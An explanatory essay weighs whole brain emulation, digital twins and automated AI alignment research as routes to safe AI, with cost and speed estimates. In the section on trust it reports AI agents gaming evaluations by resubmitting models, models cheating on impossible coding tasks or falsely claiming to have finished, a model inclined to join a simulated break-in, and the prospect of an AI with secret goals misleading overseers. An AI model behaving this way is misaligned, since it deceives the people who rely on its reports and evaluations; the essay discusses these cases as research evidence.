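Supporters of emulation often suggest that developers start by scanning a few safety researchers they trust, running many fast copies of them, and having the copies work out how to build advanced AI safely before anyone else builds a dangerous one. The emulations would need to remain the most capable minds only until they finished this work.

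The plan gets its appeal from a simple calculation. If a developer is $L$ years ahead of its nearest rival and its emulations run at a speedup of $s$, they experience

$$T = sL$$

years before the rival catches up. This is how Salamon turns a four-year lead into 4,000 years at 1,000 times human speed. She adds a less obvious advantage. Faster computers make it easier for careless people to build dangerous AI, but emulations would speed up along with the computers. From their point of view the machines would stand still, so they could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with.

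But the emulations would have to use the lead for safety work. Salamon also points out that if human researchers can design human-level AI, emulated ones can design it faster, so they could use up their lead by building that AI instead of preparing for it.

### What speed and copies each contribute

One emulation running 1,000 times faster than a person could do a thousand years of work in a year, and so could 1,000 copies running at human speed. But the fast emulation could follow a much longer chain of thought. If a proof that some AI design is safe has 200 steps that would each take a person a month and must be done in order, the fast emulation would finish in about six days. The 1,000 copies would need nearly 17 years, although they could try many approaches to each step at once.

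Copies of an emulated researcher are more useful for work that can be divided up, such as reviewing code or testing a hundred rival ideas. The copies would understand each other's notes unusually well. But they would also share blind spots, so the hundredth copy of one researcher would probably add less than the hundredth member of a team of different researchers.

Running emulated researchers faster, or copying them, doesn't speed up the rest of the world. If a test requires half an hour of training on an AI chip, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience the wait as three weeks, and extra copies would only lengthen the queue for chips. A 90-day government review would feel like about 250 years.

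To see how much this matters, let $f$ be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, with the rest going on experiments and other people's decisions. If only the thinking speeds up, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

The table shows how many years of ordinary research would fit into a four-year lead.

| Share of the work that is thinking | At 5 times human speed | At 1,000 times |
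| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 20 years | 4,000 years |
| 99% | 19 years | 364 years |
| 80% | 11 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 7 years | 8 years |

Salamon's figure is in the top row. If a fifth of the work is waiting, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would finish it less than twice as fast as emulations running at 5 times human speed.

The formula assumes emulations would do the same mix of work people do now, which is too pessimistic. Researchers with centuries to think would design better experiments and rely more on theory, and some safety work needs few experiments. But a group that theorised for centuries between experiments could also build a lot of work on a mistake before anything corrected it.

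### How much hardware an emulation would need

Salamon's calculation was conditional on plentiful hardware, while the sceptical 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition starts from existing chips.

The first step is to estimate how much memory an emulation needs. A basic model needs about 16 bytes to store the state of each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses, or 2.7 petabytes in total. Learning roughly doubles this, because the program must also track slow changes at each synapse. Storing some numbers less precisely reduces the total to about 3.5 petabytes, and leaving out the weakest synapses might reduce it to one or two. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, which leads to the memo's range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips mentioned earlier, with 20,000 as the central figure. The estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues of one to three petabytes would imply 12,500 to 37,500 chips. The similarity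 between the two ranges is a check on the arithmetic but not independent evidence, since the memo takes its basic model from their report.

Memory determines how many chips are needed only if the program can avoid a lot of wasted calculation. A simple program would update every synapse 10,000 times a second, even though a typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second. That program would need 400,000 to a million chips. The memo assumes the program would update a synapse only when a signal reaches it, but nobody has published a test of this method on anything close to 20,000 chips.

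The next step is speed. The model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and every chip has to finish a step before any of them can begin the next. If $t_c$ is the time a step takes to calculate and $t_n$ the time for everything else, mainly passing signals between chips, both in microseconds, the speedup is

$$s = \frac{100}{t_c + t_n}.$$

With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates about 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to calculate a step. At 5 times human speed, each step has to fit into 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 microseconds for communication. At 10 times human speed, each step would have to fit into 10 microseconds, which is less than the calculation alone takes. At 1,000 times human speed, it would have to fit into a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels only 30 metres.

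Running an emulation at even 5 times human speed would be a large improvement on anything achieved so far. A 2024 simulation mentioned in the memo, with 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, ran about 120 times slower than a real brain.

Running an emulation on 20,000 chips at \$2 an hour each costs \$40,000 an hour, or about \$350 million a year. At 5 times human speed, the emulation does five hours of thinking every hour, so each hour of thinking costs \$8,000. A senior knowledge worker costs about \$200 an hour, according to the memo.

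The memo uses a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. One per cent of that capacity would run about 50 emulations.

### The four-year lead at these prices

With these numbers, Salamon's four-year lead would give each emulation 20 years of thinking time. Fifty emulations would do 1,000 researcher-years of work, but no chain of reasoning could be longer than 20 years. The chips for all fifty would cost about \$70 billion.

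Biological researchers could do a similar amount of work for much less money. If emulations rest as much as people do, 50 of them running at 5 times human speed would do the work of 250 people. At \$200 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, 250 people cost about \$400 million over four years. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, about 600 people were already working full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2025. In four years they would do 2,400 researcher-years of work, compared with 1,000 for the emulations.

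This comparison is a little unfair to emulation, because developers could copy the best safety researcher 50 times, whereas nobody can hire 250 more people that good. But the researcher would have to be extraordinary to justify paying 175 times as much.

### What could make emulations faster or cheaper

The result depends mostly on how much memory each synapse needs and how quickly 20,000 chips can finish a step together. Different improvements would help with each.

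Simpler neuron models would mainly make an emulation faster. The memo's calculation treats each neuron as five connected compartments, and treating it as a single point could require up to 100 times less computation. That would almost eliminate the 11 microseconds of calculation, but the synapses would need just as much memory, so the emulation would need nearly as many chips. Communication between chips would then limit its speed. Programmers could relax that limit somewhat, because signals between distant parts of a real brain take several milliseconds to arrive, so the chips simulating those parts needn't exchange data at every step.

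Removing weak synapses would mainly reduce the cost of an emulation. If the weakest 50% to 90% are unnecessary, it would need only a half to a tenth of the memory, though the memo's central estimate already assumes some of this reduction. Nobody has checked whether removing them works in a detailed brain model. An emulated person without most of her weak synapses might still talk normally but have changed in ways that matter for safety, so developers would have to repeat the long tests of her values.

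New hardware could cut costs much more. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while 20,000 H100s at full power use about 14 million watts. Machines far cheaper than today's are therefore physically possible, perhaps with memory built into the circuits that do the calculating. Some newer AI chips already hold more than three times as much memory as an H100, though they cost more.

*Distillation*, which means training a smaller network to imitate a larger system, could reduce the computing power needed the most. Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that a computer might match the brain's abilities with about $10^{15}$ operations a second, which is roughly what a single H100 can do on the calculations that suit it best. If a distilled emulation were that efficient and fit in the chip's memory, 1% of the chips would run hundreds of thousands of researchers instead of 50. But Carlsmith's estimate is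 for some program that matches the brain's abilities, and nobody knows whether training would produce one that efficient that was still the same person.

How well distillation works would depend on what data the smaller network can learn from. If the brain divides neatly into regions, engineers could record the signals going in and out of each region of a full emulation and quickly train a replacement for that region. If they could record only what the person says and does, they would get far less information per hour. The memo's author guesses that the next few seconds of behaviour would be fairly easy to copy, but is much less confident about how someone's beliefs and memories change over months or years. To get one example of a year's change, engineers would have to run the full emulation through a year of life, which would cost about \$70 million, and the emulated person would really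 live through that year if she is conscious.

A distilled emulation would also be less trustworthy than the full one, like any part trained to give the right outputs. A full emulation could check the distilled ones' most important decisions, but would be too slow and expensive to review more than a small fraction of their work.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI companies can get research labour much more cheaply from AI models than from emulations. In 2023 OpenAI said it wanted to build a roughly human-level automated researcher for alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. By 2026 language models were doing some of this work. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap that poor supervision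 leaves, and Anthropic put the cost of their 800 hours of work at about \$18,000.

A larger test followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix in small language models, including deception, flattery and willingness to help with harmful requests. For each fault, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared their scores. A separate program tested the results, partly on a benchmark the agents never saw. For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

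The study also recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety and gave them up to eight hours each to devise a method. The recruits proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about \$4 an hour to run, not counting the chips they trained on, and the people cost \$150. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them.

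Chen and colleagues treat this contest as unfair because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts. A person who could try 150 versions might have done much better. But the agents are useful because they can make many attempts cheaply, and an emulation that costs \$8,000 an hour couldn't compete with them at this kind of work.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. Anthropic notes that such scores only approximate real misbehaviour, and that the researchers didn't test whether the gains would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

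In all this work, the agents had a score to improve. Someone still has to decide what to measure, and the agents seem weaker at this. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that when agents create new benchmarks, people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. That fits with the August result, in which people had already chosen the benchmarks. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates experiments from conceptual work, such as working out what researchers are aiming for and how to measure it, and counts designing tests as conceptual. An emulated researcher would be most useful for conceptual work, which also involves the least waiting for experiments.

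### Whether trust justifies the price

Supporters of emulation can answer that they wanted human researchers who would honestly try to make AI safe, and that low cost was never their reason. An AI that secretly had other goals could do excellent work on every task people knew how to score, then mislead those people about whether its successor was safe.

Even an AI with no secret plan could mislead them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a chain of AI systems in which each one helps to judge the safety of the next. The final judgement depends on combining evidence correctly and on answering questions that people are bad at, such as whether good behaviour in tests will continue outside them. Ten tests that seem independent may all rely on one doubtful assumption, and if it is false, all ten could be wrong.

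Some evidence already supports this worry. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed, in 29% of samples, to have finished. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a partly trained model in which Anthropic's automated evaluations found no severe misalignment. The model was nevertheless strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

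Emulated researchers would avoid some of these problems but not all. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make strange mistakes that human reviewers don't think to look for, such as giving a secret honesty test a file name that reveals its purpose. An emulation's mistakes would be more familiar. AI systems also learn from human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. An emulation wouldn't have had that training, though keeping only the copies whose reports impress people could have a similar effect. But copies of one researcher would share their errors at least as much as copies of one AI. They would also have the ordinary weaknesses of human judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, most of whom believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", an idea that physicists gave up only after experiments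 and a new theory.

The trust argument also supports using biological researchers, who are already available. They could choose the tests, study the agents' methods and make the final judgement, while AI systems did the experiments. Emulations would be worth building if a shortage of good human judgement became the main limit on safety research and there was too little time to train more people. At 5 times human speed and with 50 copies, they would ease that shortage only slightly. At 1,000 times human speed they could remove it, so the argument depends heavily on hardware that doesn't exist yet.

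Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's effort and now leads Anthropic's alignment research, hopes to avoid the choice by building a model that is as good at alignment research as people are and "that we trust more than ourselves to do this research well", as Transformer quotes him. If he succeeds, emulated researchers would add little. But people would have to judge whether he had succeeded, and Bowkis and colleagues think people could get that kind of judgement wrong.

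### An emulation as a reference for human values

An emulation could help with AI safety without doing research. Developers could treat it as a working example of human values and consult it about what another AI should do. They could ask Ruth, the emulated surgeon from earlier sections, the same question in a hundred wordings, starting her from the same saved state each time, to see whether her answer depends on the wording. They could also compare her answer after ten minutes of thought with her answer after a month.

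The memo's author doubts that this is necessary, since researchers can learn about human values from language models or by interviewing biological people, which doesn't require killing them. One emulation might also be unrepresentative, since people's values differ. At the prices above, ten minutes of Ruth's thought would cost about \$1,300, compared with about \$33 for a biological professional's. The best reason to pay more would be to learn what someone would conclude after years of reflection, which an interview can't reveal. But errors in the update rules would do the most damage over such a long reflection, and nobody could check the answer.

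The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested ways to use a person's judgement without carrying out all the thinking behind it. In a 2012 essay on "indirect normativity", he imagined defining an AI's goal as whatever a particular person would eventually decide in ideal conditions. The definition would specify the person mathematically, using detailed data about their brain. It would also describe an imaginary setting in which they had unlimited time and an enormously powerful computer, on which they could run copies of themselves or a society of advisers. At the end they would write down a function $U$ that scores possible futures. The AI would choose actions according to its best estimate of $U$.

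The AI would reason about the result of this process without anyone ever running it, much as a mathematician can say useful things about a number too large to calculate. The cost and speed of emulations would therefore not matter, but the person's stability would, because the result would depend entirely on someone who had spent an extremely long time in very strange conditions. The definition might also pick out a model that behaves quite unlike the person, since many mathematical models would fit any finite set of brain data. Finally, the approach requires an AI that pursues a goal someone has written down, and developers don't build language models that way.

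Christiano later described a scheme called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", in which a person has, say, an hour to answer a question. She can pass smaller questions to copies of herself, who can do the same in turn. If each copy asks ten questions and there are six levels below the first, one answer takes about 1.1 million copies. Each copy runs only briefly, so its thinking has less time to drift than it would over a century of reflection. But the scheme works only if people can break hard moral questions into pieces that each take an hour, and a mistake the original person tends to make could appear in the work of every copy.

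If real emulations cost \$8,000 per hour of thought, a single answer would cost about \$9 billion. Christiano planned to train AI systems to approximate the tree's answers, starting from examples of how a biological person handles small questions, so nobody would have to scan that person's brain.

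## Approximating a person from behaviour and brain recordings

*Low-fidelity emulation* extends Christiano's plan of learning from examples to a whole person. Developers collect data on what someone says and does, perhaps with some brain recordings, and build a model that predicts what that person will say or do next. The person stays alive, and the model runs on the same hardware as other AI models, so an hour of its work might cost a few dollars instead of \$8,000.

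Whether such a model would be as trustworthy as its original depends on whether it shares the person's motives or only predicts their effects.

### Interviews and questionnaires

The simplest method requires no training. Researchers put information about a person into a language model's prompt and tell the model to answer as that person would. They often call the result a digital twin.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer asked each of them about their lives and opinions for about two hours. They then answered the General Social Survey, took a personality test, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated these measures, which showed how consistent their own responses were. In the latest version of the study, the researchers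 used Claude Opus 5.5 to try to reproduce each person's answers. They removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics, such as age and politics | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
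| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. The first version of the study reported 85% on this measure, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency a twin closes. Twins built from the interview close about half of the gap, and twins built from both the interview and the survey close two-thirds.

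The games are more relevant to safety, because players could gain money at someone else's expense. The interviews didn't help here: on a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey and 0.27 with demographics alone. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The twins' choices also leaned too far towards whatever earned the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect behaviour when the incentives change.

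Twins do worse on unfamiliar questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to over 500 questions, then invited the same people to join 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods and hiring algorithms. The twins' accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 74.6% for a model given only demographics and 73.4% for one given no information about the person. Random answers were 62.9% accurate.

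Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people and their twins was 0.20. If the scores follow a bell curve, then when one of two people scores higher, that person's twin has about a 56% chance of scoring higher too. Demographics alone gave a correlation of 0.15, so the 500 answers added only a little.

The two studies are compatible. Park and colleagues used a newer model and mostly asked about topics that come up in a life story, such as religion and family. When they repeated some of the tests by Peng and colleagues, twins built from demographics again resembled a generic answerer more than the real person. Twins built from interviews and surveys matched the real person 73% of the time and the generic answerer 64%. Richer data can make a twin more individual, at least on familiar subjects.

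A twin can also fail to match a person by answering too accurately. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave twins classic problems that people tend to get wrong. For example, when people are given an arbitrary number before being asked how many African countries there are, their guesses usually shift towards that number. Three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, in about 93% to almost 100% of cases. Of 16 effects found in the human volunteers, the models reproduced between 5 and 11.

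One of these failures concerns moral judgement. Many people refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk of harm, even if the disease is more dangerous, because they would rather not cause the harm themselves. About 45% typically refuse in this scenario, but no more than 9.4% of the twins did in the five models for which Zhang and Ma give figures. The twins' answer may be better, but a twin that replaces its original's moral judgement with a more sensible one isn't a copy of that person.

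### Choices in experiments

Another approach is to train a model on people's choices instead of their descriptions of themselves. The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) present as a general model of human cognition. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Binz and colleagues converted data from 160 psychological experiments into ordinary language and trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model whose weights anyone can download, to predict what the participants did. Centaur did remarkably well on the team's own benchmark for predicting human behaviour, and its internal representations seemed to become more humanlike during training.

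Centaur learns from many people at once, so it is mainly a model of how people behave in experiments and not an emulation of any one person. It could still be a starting point for such an emulation. To model Ruth, the surgeon from earlier sections, developers could start with a system that already predicts human choices fairly well and adjust it with a few thousand of her choices. This way, they would need to measure only how she differs from other people.

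Binz and colleagues also take Centaur's success as a sign that it works somewhat like a human mind. This is plausible up to a point. A system that predicts choices in many different tasks can't memorise a separate trick for each, and the most efficient way to predict people may be to represent what they want and believe. But Centaur may represent these wants and beliefs without having them itself, as a good poker player does with an opponent's.

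### Recordings of living brains

Two people can act the same way for different reasons, and their brain activity might reflect the difference. Suppose Ruth and a colleague both turn down a bribe. Ruth is never tempted, while the colleague is tempted but afraid. A model that had to predict their brain activity as well as their behaviour would have to distinguish between them.

Existing methods record a living human brain only coarsely. Functional MRI measures changes in blood flow over seconds, and each point in the image averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Electrodes can follow single neurons, but only a tiny fraction of those in the brain. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* describes a 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang, which argues that a digital twin of a brain is limited more by how much anyone can measure, check and update in one living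 person than by how many neurons a computer can simulate. The review recommends combining detailed microscopy of small regions with statistical maps of cell types and an MRI scan of the whole brain. Most of the fine detail in such a model would come from other people's brains.

In 2025 a team led by Andreas Tolias reported a model trained on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice while they watched films. After a little further training on a new mouse, the model could predict how that animal's neurons would respond to new films and to kinds of images it had not been trained on, such as moving dots. This is good evidence that a model can learn part of a brain's response to the outside world without a wiring diagram. However, the visual cortex responds fairly directly to what is on the screen, and researchers know of no similarly direct link between a stimulus and something like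 conscience.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* discusses a more ambitious version, the *embodied digital twin*, which models the brain and body together. At each moment $t$, let $n_t$ be the recorded brain activity, $m_t$ the movements of the body, and $s_t$ what the senses receive. Researchers train a model to predict the next activity and movement from everything before them:

$$(n_{t+1}, m_{t+1}) \sim p(\,\cdot \mid n_{\le t},\, m_{\le t},\, s_{\le t}).$$

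The model then controls a virtual body. The body makes the predicted movement, the simulated world returns new sensations, and the model predicts the next step.

Running the model in a loop is a much harder test than predicting a recording. During training, the model predicts from what the real animal did. Once it runs alone, it has to predict from its own output, including its mistakes. A small error can lead to a situation that the real animal was never in, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. A model could therefore predict the next second very accurately and still behave strangely after an hour.

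*NeuroAI for AI Safety* favours copying selected features, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate, over indiscriminately copying a whole person, even an admirable one. It warns that a replica could behave in unintended ways if its physical details were wrong or its experiences differed from the original person's. Identical twins, for example, have almost the same genes, but their lives can turn out very differently.

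### How much information a person leaves behind

A rough calculation shows how little of the brain an interview could capture. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated that people convey about 39 bits of information a second when they speak, in a range of languages. Two hours of continuous speech would therefore contain

$$39 \times 7{,}200 \approx 2.8 \times 10^5 \text{ bits}.$$

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the brain's 170 trillion synapses need about 100 bits each, or $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ bits in total. At 39 bits a second, someone would have to talk nonstop for about 14 million years to convey that much.

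The table compares this with two richer sources. Its brain imaging row assumes 100,000 points that each give one useful bit a second, which is generous because neighbouring points provide mostly the same information.

| Source | Bits | How many times more the wiring contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two hours of speech | $2.8 \times 10^5$ | 60 billion |
| Two hours of speech a day for 60 years | $6 \times 10^9$ | 3 million |
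| 100 hours of brain imaging | $3.6 \times 10^{10}$ | 500,000 |
| The brain's wiring | $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ | 1 |

Real interviews contain even less. The transcripts in Park's study averaged 6,491 words, or roughly 84,000 bits at 13 bits a word.

One reply is that nobody needs to learn a brain from nothing, because people share most of their structure. Singling out one person among 8 billion takes only 33 bits. Describing that person takes more, but the description might still be short. If Ruth's character consisted of 1,000 traits that each took 10 bits to specify, the total would be 10,000 bits, and a two-hour interview could contain several times that much. The language model would supply everything she has in common with other people. The mouse model relies on the same principle, and needs only a little extra data for each new animal.

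It is unclear how strong this reply is. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, a speculative proposal to grow a simulated brain from simulated cells, puts the information in human DNA at 750 megabytes, or about 6 billion bits, which is less than a millionth of the estimate for the wiring. The rest of the wiring information must come from chance, general rules of growth, and experience. Much of the chance variation may not affect who someone is, but experience certainly does, and nobody knows how many important bits it adds.

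When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, the twins' accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A random 20% of an interview therefore provides about three-quarters of its benefit over demographics. Supporters of low-fidelity emulation can take this as evidence that a small amount of information provides much of the benefit. But it also suggests that more hours of the same kind of interview would add very little, and the twins still fell well short of people's own consistency.

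### Whether predicting a person reproduces their motives

The amount of information matters less than what it is about. Suppose Ruth has never taken a bribe, and there are two possible explanations. Under explanation $A$, she thinks bribery is wrong. Under $B$, she is afraid of getting caught. After observing her answers and actions $d_1, d_2, \ldots$, someone who weighs the evidence correctly should judge the odds to be

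$$\frac{P(A \mid d_1, d_2, \ldots)}{P(B \mid d_1, d_2, \ldots)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \prod_i \frac{P(d_i \mid A)}{P(d_i \mid B)},$$

treating the observations as independent under each explanation.

In an interview, Ruth will say that bribery is wrong whichever explanation is true. Each such answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so 10,000 of them leave the odds unchanged. Suppose she once returned money that nobody could have traced to her. If the chance of this is 90% under $A$ and 10% under $B$, learning of it multiplies the odds in favour of $A$ by nine. A few well-chosen observations can be more informative than a lifetime of recorded conversation, but the most informative behaviour is rare and often goes unrecorded.

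A faithful scan would copy whichever mechanism was there, even if nobody knew which it was. Training on behaviour may produce neither $A$ nor $B$, whether engineers use it instead of a scan or to fill gaps in one. Park and colleagues describe how their twins sometimes find an answer elsewhere in the transcript and sometimes infer it, for example that a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. A detective could reason about a suspect in the same way without wanting what the suspect wants.

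One could argue that a machine's motives don't matter if it always does what it predicts Ruth would do and its predictions are right, because it will then behave as well as she does. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* mentions a similar suggestion from a commenter called Nesov, who thought people might achieve uploading without a scan by predicting a person's important decisions. The argument is reasonable, and it may be good enough for everyday decisions. For example, a machine could show a hospital how Ruth would word a letter to a patient without caring about the patient.

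It is least convincing for the decisions that make safety hard. A powerful AI's important choices would be ones that no human had ever faced, so nobody could collect examples of them. The experiments suggest that when a twin lacks evidence about the individual, it falls back on the underlying language model. The twins in Peng's study scored only 1.4 points higher than the same language model with no information about the person. In unfamiliar situations, a model of Ruth would therefore mostly be the language model imitating how she talks. Its safety would depend on the language model's own values, so developers would still have the problem that copying Ruth was supposed to solve.

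Better data might reduce this dependence. Park and colleagues also trained an open language model on other participants' interviews and answers, which raised its accuracy on the survey to 75.2% and brought its overall pattern of answers closer to that of real people. If developers recorded thousands of volunteers making hard choices with real stakes, a model might learn how character generally relates to behaviour under pressure. But so far the trained model has failed in the games too, giving nearly everyone the same answer and erring towards generosity instead of profit.

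### Modelling how a person changes

A person's answers also change over the years. In the notation from the first section, the brain's state $x$ produces outputs through $g$ and changes through $f$. An interview samples outputs from roughly one state, so it provides a lot of information about $g$ at that moment but very little about $f$, which determines how Ruth would respond to a bereavement or a decade of unusual power.

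Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, makes a similar distinction. He argues that a person's style and traits are fairly cheap to copy, while the way experience changes them is much harder. Strangers who talk to a copy briefly would mostly notice the first, and people who knew the original well would eventually notice the second. He proposes measuring a copy by how well a judge can tell it from the original. If a judge is right a fraction $a$ of the time, the copy's score is

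$$1 - |2a - 1|.$$

A stranger who is right 52% of the time gives it a score of 0.96. Ruth's husband might be right 90% of the time after a year of conversations, which would give it a score of only 0.2.

Brunet thinks a good copy should have the same range of likely responses to each situation as its original had. He doesn't expect it to do exactly what the original does years later, because even the original could have turned out differently. He compares this standard to climate rather than weather. It is sensible but hard to test, since Ruth lives only one life. Researchers could instead build models of 1,000 people, wait five years, and check whether those who had divorced or become managers changed in the ways their models predicted.

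Zhang and Ma found an early sign of this problem when they asked twins about attitudes at different stages of the Covid-19 pandemic. Telling the models the date and what was happening at the time made little difference to their accuracy, even though they usually recognised the events.

Brunet also conjectures that an agent that knows it can be reset will stop behaving like someone whose actions have lasting consequences. This concern applies equally to a faithful emulation, so it gives no reason to prefer one method over the other.

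Low-fidelity emulation has one advantage over a destructive scan: Ruth is still alive to disagree with the model. If her model made 10,000 decisions a week, she could review 100 of them at random. If 1% were seriously wrong, she would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one serious mistake in the first week, and the developers could use her corrections to improve the model. She could also review the decisions for which the model's confidence was lowest. But she can work only at human speed, and she might miss a mistake that sounded like something she would say.

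### The Foresight workshops' view

Foresight Institute's workshops treated low-fidelity emulation as a possible way to get some of emulation's benefits sooner. At the 2023 meeting, one group proposed recording video and sound throughout a mouse's life, training a network to act as the mouse did, and comparing the two on new tasks. A scan of the mouse's brain wiring would provide a further check. The group estimated the cost at about \$10 million. The project came sixth of eight in a vote by participants. The three winners concerned imaging methods, emulating very simple nervous systems, and brain-computer interfaces.

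The 2024 meeting gave the idea more attention. Rao reports rough estimates of \$20 million and four years for a mouse, and \$1 billion to \$2 billion and seven years for a human. The estimate for a full emulation is \$2 billion to \$4 billion and at least ten years. These figures are very uncertain. The group working on low-fidelity emulation allowed 20 years for a comprehensive human model, and participants didn't all agree on the timelines.

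Participants hoped that the approach would produce a humanlike AI that was easy to modify and worked with existing training methods. They also listed two problems: the shortage of data and the difficulty of covering enough kinds of behaviour for the model to be reliable in new situations. Large collections of brain and behaviour data could also help someone manipulate the people whose data they contain. The group working on full emulation described its own approach as safer, though it thought combining the two might help.

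Researchers could combine the two approaches by adding recordings of Ruth's everyday behaviour and brain activity to the tests she took before a scan, and using both to correct her emulation. But this would lose the shortcut's advantages of low cost and keeping the original person alive.

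## Whether emulation research would speed up dangerous AI

Anyone who tries to copy a person, whether from a scan or from recordings, will produce brain data and working models of parts of the brain long before finishing the copy. AI developers could use these to build more capable machines that don't have any person's values. This problem, called *spillover*, may be the most serious objection to funding emulation research, because it applies even if emulated people would be as trustworthy as supporters hope.

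### How partial emulations could help AI developers

A *partial brain emulation* models some part or function of the brain but not a whole person. Even an accurate simulation of how a single neuron changes over several weeks would count.

Suppose neuroscientists who hope to emulate Ruth, the surgeon from earlier sections, find an update rule that predicts how synapses change in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and test it in an emulated mouse. The mouse would be harmless, but an AI company could run the same rule in a network with a thousand times as many neurons, roughly the difference between a mouse's cortex and a human's, and train it to write software. The company's system might learn from far fewer examples than a language model needs, and it would have none of Ruth's compassion. Meanwhile, the neuroscientists would still lack a human scan, a model of the regions that regulate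 emotion, and a way to test whether a copy had kept its values.

AI developers might not need the rule. They could train a network to reproduce recordings of brain activity, much as they train language models to reproduce text, and then train it further on useful tasks. An emulation programme would spend decades scanning and recording insects, mice and monkeys before it reached a person, and someone would very likely use such expensive data in the meantime. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and others have suggested that this kind of research could lead to powerful AI well before it led to an emulation.

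### Why Bostrom feared brain-like AI most

Eth explains why Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI the most dangerous of the three routes. It would be messier than an AI designed from the ground up, so programmers would find it harder to give it the values they chose. An emulation might be messier still, but unlike neuromorphic AI, it would already have human values such as compassion if the original person did.

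Eth draws this as a J-shaped curve, with similarity to a human brain on the horizontal axis and expected safety on the vertical axis. Safety is moderate for de novo AI and falls as the design becomes more brain-like. It then rises steeply, to above its starting level, as the machine approaches a full copy of a person.

The left side of the curve is less convincing than it was in 2017. Language models are de novo AI, but their inner workings are messy too, so a brain-like AI might not be much harder to align than what companies already build. It could still be more dangerous, because it might be more capable and because safety researchers would have to redevelop the methods they had built for language models.

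### Tools that might favour emulation

Eth thinks developers could avoid the bottom of the curve by choosing carefully which technology to speed up. He suggests *nanoscale neural probes*, devices that would record activity inside huge numbers of individual synapses at once in a living brain. They did not exist when he wrote. He considers emulation unlikely without them, because so much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and involves around 200 uncommon signalling chemicals as well as the ten or so common ones. Designers of neuromorphic AI need only the brain's general principles and can fill any gaps with ordinary algorithms, so probes would help emulation more than they would help neuromorphic AI.

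More computing power would also favour emulation over neuromorphic AI, since emulation needs more of it. But Eth warns that more computing power could let people build an AI by brute force without understanding it.

He accepts that probes would help neuromorphic AI overtake de novo AI. But he argues that emulation and neuromorphic AI rely on similar science and should arrive at around the same time, whereas de novo AI could arrive much earlier or later than either. A shift of a few years is therefore more likely to change which of the first two arrives first than whether either arrives before de novo AI.

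For example, suppose emulation and neuromorphic AI are equally likely to come first, and the gap between their arrival dates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 years. A two-year push raises emulation's chance of coming first from 50% to 66%. If the gap between neuromorphic and de novo AI has a standard deviation of 20 years, the same push raises neuromorphic AI's chance of arriving before de novo AI from 50% to only 54%.

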